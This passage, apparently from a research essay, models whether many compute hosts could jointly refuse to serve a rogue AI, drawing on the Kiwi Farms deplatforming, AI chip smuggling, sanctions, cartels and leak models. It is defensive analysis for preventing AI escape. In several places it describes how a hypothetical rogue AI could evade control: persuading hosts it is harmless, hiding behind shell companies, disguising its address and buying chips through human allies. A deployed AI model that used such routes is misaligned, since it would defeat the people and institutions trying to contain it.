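Hosts, like these states, would gain less from defecting if others found out sooner. Aarne and Petrie also warn that an agreement that only monitors its members could collapse suddenly after one violation, because everyone still has the computing capacity to join the race. Hosts that refused to serve a rogue AI would also keep their machines, so they could change their minds within hours. But the threat of catastrophe would deter one of 209 hosts less than it deters two great powers, because a single host may think its choice makes no difference. In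 the model, any detected violation also ends the agreement, whereas a coalition of hosts could continue without the defector.

### Honest disagreement

Even hosts that wanted only to do the right thing might defect if they disagreed about whether the AI was dangerous. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider people who can each act alone on behalf of everyone. Each wants to act only if it would do good, but estimates the action's value with some error. Whether anyone acts therefore depends on the most favourable estimate, which in a large group is likely to be much too high.

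Let V be the true value of serving the AI, which is negative if the AI is dangerous, and let F(z) be the chance that a host's error is below z. A host wrongly approves if its error is larger than −V, so

P(at least one wrongly approves) = 1 − F(−V)ⁿ.

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and V is −1. One host would go wrong 16 per cent of the time. With four hosts, the chance that at least one does is about 50 per cent, and with 209 it is practically certain. The running example's 1 per cent for each host corresponds to a V of about −2.3, which means the harm is more than twice the typical error in judging it. With 209 hosts, the chance of at least one defector would be 25 per cent at a V of −3 and less than 1 per cent at −4. Clearer evidence that the AI was dangerous would help a great deal because it would reduce the errors, though a persuasive AI would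 try to increase them.

Bostrom and colleagues note that the same problem arises when one member can spoil something that needs everybody's participation, as one host can spoil a joint refusal to serve the AI. They suggest that the members share their evidence, or that each asks what it would mean to be the only one who disagrees. A host that alone thinks the AI harmless should suspect that its judgement is the most mistaken. The group could also vote. With five hosts and V at −1, the chance that at least one wrongly approves is 58 per cent, while the chance that a majority does is 3 per cent.

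One objection is that lone dissenters are sometimes right. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have opposed the leak. A government might likewise call an AI rogue because it exposed official wrongdoing, and a host that kept it running could be doing a public service. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember such cases more easily than the failures, and that a vote could include people outside the group. But a vote binds only hosts willing to accept the result, so it would not stop a host that knew the AI was dangerous and wanted the money.

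## Check the model against past refusals to supply

No host has yet had to refuse a rogue AI, but suppliers have often tried to withhold something from a determined customer, and two recent attempts are unusually well documented. In 2022 internet companies tried to push the harassment forum Kiwi Farms offline, and since that year the United States has tried to keep its most advanced AI chips out of China. The two cases have very different defeat thresholds, because the forum could survive with very little outside help, while China needs chips in very large numbers.

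### A forum that could survive on one host

Kiwi Farms is a forum, opened in 2013, whose members collect personal details about people they dislike and harass them. In August 2022 a member falsely told police in Ontario that a Canadian trans activist had committed murders and was planning more, and armed officers came for her. She responded with a Twitter campaign to make companies stop serving the forum. The campaign mainly targeted Cloudflare, which shielded the forum from floods of hostile traffic that would otherwise have made it unreachable.

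Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023), in *No Easy Way Out*, measured what happened next. They had been copying the forum's public posts for years, so their data cover its whole history to the end of 2022, with 10.1 million posts by about 59,000 active users. They added 525,000 messages from its Telegram channels, estimates of web traffic to its six main addresses, the posts of the rival forum Lolcow Farm and about 11,000 tweets from the campaign. They also read the companies' public statements.

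| Date in 2022 | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 September | Cloudflare withdraws, 12 days after the campaign began |
| 5 September | DDoS-Guard, the Russian company that replaced it, withdraws |
| 15 September | DiamWall, the next replacement, withdraws |
| 19–26 September | The forum is completely offline |
| 23–29 October | The forum is offline again after Zayo, a large network operator, blocks it |
| 30 October | The forum returns and stays up, with short interruptions |

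The researchers compared daily activity before and after 3 September, using data from July to December. Posts, threads, active users and traffic all fell by about half. If you picked a day at random from each period, the later day would have fewer posts about 19 times in 20. Lolcow Farm showed no significant change, so a general decline in such forums probably doesn't explain the drop. Most of the loss came from casual members, 87 per cent of whom left. About half of the most active members stayed, and the researchers counted nearly 1,500 newcomers.

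The refusal therefore worked if its purpose was to damage the forum, but not if its purpose was to remove it. The forum was completely offline on 15 of the 120 days from 3 September to the end of the year.

Those two gaps help to test the running example, in which 209 hosts with a 1 per cent yearly rate produce a new defector every 175 days on average. The forum took only about a week to recover each time. If a host serves a customer for an average time d, and finding the next host takes an average time g, the customer has a host for a share of the time equal to

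d / (d + g).

If the authorities stopped each host after a week, the AI would have a host 4 per cent of the time with a gap of 175 days between hosts, and half the time with a gap of a week. How fast we assume the AI can search therefore matters as much as how fast we assume the authorities can act. But ordinary web hosting is much easier to find than a GPU cluster, and the forum's owner could ask for it openly.

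### The owner becomes the supplier

The forum recovered partly by doing without suppliers. *Cutting a Hydra's Head* (Yen, 2025) traces this through the owner's public messages. In October 2022 the owner reported that he had rebuilt everything from scratch, moved about seven terabytes of content to new storage, put servers in several countries and added machines to screen incoming traffic. In 2023 he bought more servers, so that no single hosting company could shut the site down, and began using his own replacement for Cloudflare's protection. Vu and colleagues found that the forum had moved to 1776 Solutions, a company its owner had also founded.

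The running example doesn't account for this. A customer that sets up its own host doesn't need any of the 209 to defect, so the refusal can fail even if p is zero for all of them. A rogue AI with a human ally could do the same by buying second-hand chips.

The forum owned its servers but still depended on connections to other networks. Only about 15 networks belong to the top tier, which can reach every other network without paying for the connection. At least four of them, Lumen, Arelion, GTT and Zayo, blocked the forum at times from late October. If the whole top tier had done so, hardly anyone could have reached the forum. But according to Yen, the owner announced on 14 January 2023 that none of these networks was blocking it any longer. He had asked forum members who were customers of these companies to complain. The coalition had its best chance at this layer because there were few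 suppliers, but the refusal lasted less than three months.

In a layer with even fewer suppliers, one hesitated because it would be so hard to replace. Harica, a Greek organisation, is one of only two that issue security certificates for sites on the dark web, the part of the internet that people reach through special software. In May 2023 it gave the forum three days to find another issuer. Its staff then received threats, but Vu and colleagues report that it postponed the decision because of a polite message pointing out how few alternatives existed. This differs from the volunteer's dilemma, in which people hold back because they expect somebody else to act.

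### Forty-two providers in sixteen months

Campaigners disagree with the study's pessimism. Speaking for the group End Kiwi Farms, Fong-Jones (2023) reported in *Reverse engineering hate* that 42 providers had dropped the forum in 16 months. The work took 12 volunteers, thousands of hours, legal teams in four countries and about £100,000 for litigation.

This count gives a rough removal time. Forty-two withdrawals in 16 months is one every 12 days. As in the shop example, if the forum used six outside providers at a time, each would have lasted about 70 days on average. Six is a guess, but Fong-Jones's diagram of the forum's network in November 2022 shows at least that many. The estimate also fits the campaigners' procedure. They complained to the provider closest to the forum, waited a week, and then went up the chain of suppliers, waiting several weeks at each step. In the running example,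 an average of 70 days would put the chance of an active defector at 33 per cent.

Removing a host that serves a rogue AI could take longer than this, because the AI would try to hide, whereas the forum published its own address and anyone could look up which networks carried it. It could also take less time, because a government facing a dangerous AI would have more power than a dozen volunteers. But the government might be slow to use that power. Vu and colleagues expect that a regulator that had to go to court for each provider in turn would need months for steps that companies took within hours or days.

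Fong-Jones also argues that the study covers only what outsiders could see, that some apparent newcomers may be old members who lost their passwords, and that four months is too short to judge a process that takes years. She asks whether the forum's funding and owner make it an exceptional case.

The researchers had partly dealt with the problem of the newcomers. They compared new usernames with old ones and found that about 5 per cent probably belonged to returning members, though this method would miss anybody who chose a new name. The objection about time is fair, but later events don't suggest that the campaign succeeded. The forum retreated mainly to the dark web from May to July 2023 and then tried to return to the ordinary web. Yen notes that Kiwi Farms stayed online on 18 November 2025, when a fault at Cloudflare took down many of the world's largest sites for several hours. The forum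 had lost Cloudflare as its main supplier, so the fault didn't affect it.

The forum has since fought regulators too, joining the message board 4chan in August 2025 in a lawsuit over Britain's enforcement of its Online Safety Act. According to The Record, the two sites argue that they comply fully with American law. In March 2026 Ofcom was still dealing with questions about its costs and penalties in the matter (*Freedom of Information request*, 2026).

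The campaign itself did not last as long. It fell from nearly 900 tweets on its busiest day to fewer than 100 a day within weeks. After the forum went down, the activist who had started the campaign announced that Kiwi Farms was dead and that she was moving on. A small group continued, but most of the public pressure had gone before the forum's second return. Suppliers trying to deny service to a rogue AI would have to keep refusing for as long as it kept looking for a supplier.

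### Chips that cross a border

American export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to China, but smugglers have found many ways around them. In 2023 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) predicted that smugglers could get thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips into China a year. It thought the number should ideally be in the tens or hundreds.

The estimate for 2024 was higher. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests* (2025) gives a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand smuggled chips, based on open sources and a probability model. Epoch AI's summary of the same research gives a figure of more than 100,000. If the world's stock grew by about 5 million H100-equivalents that year, as Epoch AI's growth rate roughly implies, 100,000 chips would be about 2 per cent of that growth. The lower end of the range would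 be 0.2 per cent, and 300,000 chips would be 6 per cent.

Another way to estimate smuggling is to add up individual allegations. Epoch AI did this and estimated that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, a quarter of the computing power that China had imported legally or made itself. It warns that the true total could be higher or lower, since courts have not yet confirmed most of the allegations and some smuggling has probably gone unnoticed.

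So the chance of at least one leak was 100 per cent, but whether the controls failed depends on their aim and on how much was smuggled. The alleged total is about 1.5 per cent of the world's AI computing, and Google alone owns about 17 times as much. Smuggling on this scale did not defeat the controls if they were meant to stop China from matching American companies. But if the aim was to keep any Chinese developer below 100,000 H100-equivalents, the alleged total is about three times that limit and could have defeated the controls, provided that one developer got the chips.

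Smuggled chips also accumulate, so even a low rate of smuggling can build up a large stock. A hosting company can end its service in an afternoon, but nobody is likely to recover a smuggled chip once it is running in another country. Its removal time is therefore its lifetime, which could be five years or more.

Prosecutions may reduce smuggling. In December 2025, the US Department of Justice announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. That would be about 5,000 chips, assuming $30,000 each. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) notes that China's long history of smuggling American technology has rarely led to penalties. If the authorities caught only one smuggler in twenty, the fine would have to be twenty times the profit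 for smugglers to break even on average.

### Renting what the law forbids you to buy

Chinese companies can also use restricted chips without owning them. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes how INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, trained AI systems on about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, signed a $1.2 billion contract with a Japanese cloud provider to use 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips. Each B200 has a little more than twice the rated speed of an H100, so the contract covers roughly 34,000 H100-equivalents, more than the average small host owns in the running example.

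These rentals are legal under American law, and would be even if the chips were in the United States. The Japanese provider didn't defect, because nobody had required it to refuse. This matters for counting suppliers because a coalition with loyal members can still fail if its rules don't cover the service the customer wants, or the country it comes from.

By May 2026 the House of Representatives had again passed a bill to close the gap, the Remote Access Security Act, after an earlier version stalled in the Senate. The bill would let the government treat remote access to chips as an export. Tan points out that the customer could still hide behind a shell company, disguise its internet address or split its work between several data centres. A rogue AI could use the same tricks, which would make its host an unwitting defector.

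Some people have argued for leaving the gap open. Renting may let American intelligence agencies see what Chinese developers are doing, and the government could bargain by threatening to end it later. Neither argument would apply easily to a rogue AI. Watching it on a known machine might help investigators, but the coalition might want to stop it from running at all.

At $80,000 a chip, Tencent's contract would cost about $3 per chip-hour over three years, or $1.83 over five. An older, slower H100 rented for $2.65 an hour on a yearly contract in May 2026. So renting legally through a third country doesn't seem to have cost Tencent much extra, although longer contracts are usually cheaper per hour. Smuggled chips presumably cost more because somebody has to risk prosecution.

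China has also supplied itself. Epoch AI finds that Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China in the year to April 2026, at least by the chips' rated speed. This happened after Nvidia's official sales there paused. So a refusal can speed up a customer's search for a substitute, as it did with the forum's servers, though a chip industry takes far longer to build.

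### Sanctions and the size of a coalition

Forums and chips are only two cases, but researchers have studied hundreds of economic sanctions. In *Busted Sanctions* (2015), the political scientist Bryan Early examined American sanctions between 1950 and 2002 and found that they were less likely to succeed when third countries expanded their trade with the target. Many of these countries were American allies, and most traded for profit rather than to help the target. The United Arab Emirates, for example, became an important trading route to Iran. A coalition that looked only for suppliers sympathetic to a rogue AI would miss those that defect for profit.

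Navin Bapat and Clifton Morgan's *Multilateral versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered* (2009) found that sanctions by many countries succeeded more often than sanctions by one. Some early research had found the opposite, as the weakest-link argument might suggest. The 2009 paper used a newer dataset, covering sanctions that governments threatened or imposed between 1971 and 2000.

Their finding is consistent with the formula for at least one defector, where n is the number of suppliers in the market, whether or not they have joined the coalition. A supplier outside the coalition may have a p close to 100 per cent. Suppose ten of the 209 hosts would serve anybody who paid. At least one defector would be practically certain until all ten joined and became as reliable as the others. The chance would then fall to 88 per cent. Recruiting existing suppliers therefore lowers the risk, which rises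 only when new suppliers enter the market.

Two other differences limit what we can learn about hosts from sanctions. Researchers usually count sanctions as successful if the target gives way politically, which can happen even when plenty of goods get through. Governments may also find it easier to form large coalitions against targets that were already likely to give way, in which case coalition size would correlate with success without causing it.

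### How long cartels last

Cartels resemble withholding coalitions because every member could profit by defecting. Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow reviewed studies of cartels in *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006) and found that cartels lasted about five years on average across the studies. Many collapsed within a year, while many others lasted five to ten years and a few lasted for decades.

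If cartels failed at a constant rate and lasted five years on average, about 18 per cent of those remaining would end each year, and there would be no second group of long-lived ones. The simplest explanation for that group is that some cartels are much better organised than others. If the same is true of withholding coalitions, surviving the first year would be good evidence that a coalition will survive the next, as in the case where p is fixed but unknown.

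Calculating p from the average would treat every cartel failure as a defection, whatever the cause. If a cartel had ten members and ended as soon as one defected, a five-year average would imply a rate of 2 per cent a year for each member. But Levenstein and Suslow found that cheating was a smaller problem for cartels than new competitors or the difficulty of adjusting agreements when the market changed. New competitors are a concern for hosts too, because the number of GPU clouds is rising fast.

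In a later study of 81 international cartels, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), Levenstein and Suslow separated cartels that the authorities ended from those that fell apart by themselves. Cartels that punished suspected cheats were more likely to fall apart, while those with a plan for compensating members were less likely to. The punishments may not have caused the break-ups, because a cartel with many cheats has more of them to punish. Still, the result is a reason for a coalition not to rely on penalties alone, and it could also pay hosts for the business they turn down.

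### What these records can measure

Past refusals let us estimate some of the quantities we had to invent in earlier sections. The table gives rough values from the two main cases.

| Quantity | Evidence | Rough value | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until a provider withdraws | Kiwi Farms | Two days to about 10 weeks | The forum was easy to trace |
| Time to recover after losing every provider | Kiwi Farms | About a week | Only two long gaps, and web hosting is common |
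| Share of supply that leaks | Smuggled chips, 2024 | About 2%, possibly 0.2% to 6% | Smugglers hide their trade |
| Extra cost to the customer | Tencent's rental contract | No clear increase | The contract was legal |

None of these is a value of p. To estimate p for web hosts, we would need to know how many companies the forum's owner approached and how many said yes. Vu and colleagues note that hundreds of server rental companies banned the forum between 2014 and 2019 without affecting its overall activity. This shows that many refusals can have little effect, but we can't calculate an acceptance rate without knowing how many companies accepted.

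The 2 per cent leakage figure can't be used as p for suppliers either, because it measures the share of chips smuggled, not the share of suppliers who would smuggle them. One dishonest reseller could account for thousands of smuggled chips. The same 2 per cent could come from a few very unreliable companies or from small losses at nearly all of them.

A more serious problem is that the past cases involved a different kind of danger. Cloudflare at first defended serving the forum by arguing that companies should not decide what people may read without a court order. A reseller who ships chips to China has little reason to think that the shipment will kill him. If a rogue AI threatened everybody, hosts would have to consider their own survival as well as their income, and far fewer might be willing to serve it. An estimate based on past cases would then greatly overstate the chance of willing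 defection.

These cases may be a better guide to unwitting defection. A host that believes its customer is an ordinary business behaves the same way whether the real customer is a chip smuggler, a banned forum or a rogue AI. Raising the stakes would lower this part of p only if hosts checked their customers more carefully as a result. In the invented breakdown of the 10 per cent figure, unwitting and compromised hosts made up four-fifths. If that were right, universal fear of the AI might remove only the other fifth.

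### A model of leaking conspiracies

There is a well-known attempt to estimate a p of this kind from history. David Robert Grimes, a physicist, asked in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016) how long a large conspiracy could stay secret. If N people know the secret and each has a yearly chance p of revealing it, his formula for the chance of exposure within t years is

L(t) = 1 − e^(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N]).

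The part in square brackets is the formula for at least one defector. Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out: the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study, which left men with syphilis untreated, and a scandal over unreliable forensic science at the FBI.

| Secret | People assumed to know | Years until exposure | Implied p a year |
|---|---|---|---|
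| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 0.025% |

Each value of p gives an even chance that the secret would have been exposed by the time it came out. Grimes used the lowest value, about four in a million, to give the conspirators the benefit of the doubt. He calculated that a faked moon landing involving 411,000 people would have had a 95 per cent chance of exposure within 3.7 years.

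Much of the 3.7-year figure comes from the form of the equation. Grimes used the part in brackets as a rate, but it is a yearly probability and so can't exceed 1. As a result, the formula can't reach 95 per cent in less than about three years, however many people know the secret. Multiplying everyone's chances of staying silent, as the running example does, would give 1.8 years for the moon landing. For the 209 hosts, Grimes's formula would give a 58 per cent chance of at least one defector in a year, instead of 88 per cent.

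Critics also noticed that if the people who know the secret die off quickly, the calculated chance that it has come out by a given date first rises and then falls. This is impossible, because a secret that has come out can't become secret again.

The data are a bigger problem than the algebra. The 30,000 people in the PRISM case are roughly the agency's whole staff, most of whom may have known nothing about the programme. If only 3,000 knew, p would be ten times as high. The three estimates of p already differ by a factor of 60. Suppose each of the 209 hosts had 100 employees, any one of whom could let a rogue AI in, and each employee's chance of doing so was one of Grimes's values of p. The chance that at least one would let it in within a year would be 8 per cent with the lowest value and over 99 per cent with the highest.

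It makes more sense to borrow the values for whistle-blowers, since a willing host would have to keep its own staff quiet. If 100 employees knew, there would be a 0.04 to 2.4 per cent chance each year that one of them would speak out. At either rate, waiting for staff to speak out would be a very slow way to discover a defector. But employees who believed that their customer might kill them would surely speak out sooner than people keeping an ordinary official secret.

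### Why failures alone can't reveal p

Grimes could only use conspiracies that people had discovered. The sample therefore leaves out secrets that never came out, which might show a much lower p. This is *selection bias*, an error that arises when the outcome being studied affects which cases enter the sample.

The same bias would affect an estimate of p based on famous cases in which a refusal to supply failed. Suppose many past refusals each involved 209 independent suppliers with a p of 0.1 per cent a year. About 19 per cent of the refusals would fail within a year, with an average of 1.1 defectors in each failure. If historians recorded only the failures, dividing 1.1 by 209 would give a p of 0.53 per cent, more than five times the true value.

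Collecting more failures wouldn't help. If the true p were 0.01 per cent, the failures would still have about one defector each, and the same calculation would give 0.48 per cent. The records of failures would look almost identical in both cases, although refusals would fail about nine times as often in one as in the other. We could tell the cases apart only with records of the refusals that held, and few people write about those.

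Hidden defections bias the estimate in the opposite direction. A reseller that smuggles chips without getting caught appears to be complying with the coalition, so known cases understate how often suppliers defect. The two errors may not cancel out, and nobody knows which is larger.

Some researchers state the limits of such a sample. In *Price Fixing: The Probability of Getting Caught* (1991), Peter Bryant and E. Woodrow Eckard estimated that the American authorities had at most a 13 to 17 per cent chance of catching a price-fixing cartel in a given year. They presented this as an upper limit because their sample contained only cartels that had been caught, and including those that escaped would lower the figure.

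The data that Bapat and Morgan used suggest a partial remedy. They include threats of sanctions as well as sanctions that governments imposed, so they cover cases in which the target gave way to the threat alone. A comparable record for hosts would list every suspicious customer that applied, including those the host turned away, and how long each accepted customer stayed. Hosts could start keeping such records for fraudsters and sanctioned buyers now. These records would help to estimate how often hosts are deceived, but not how many would knowingly serve an AI that threatened everyone.
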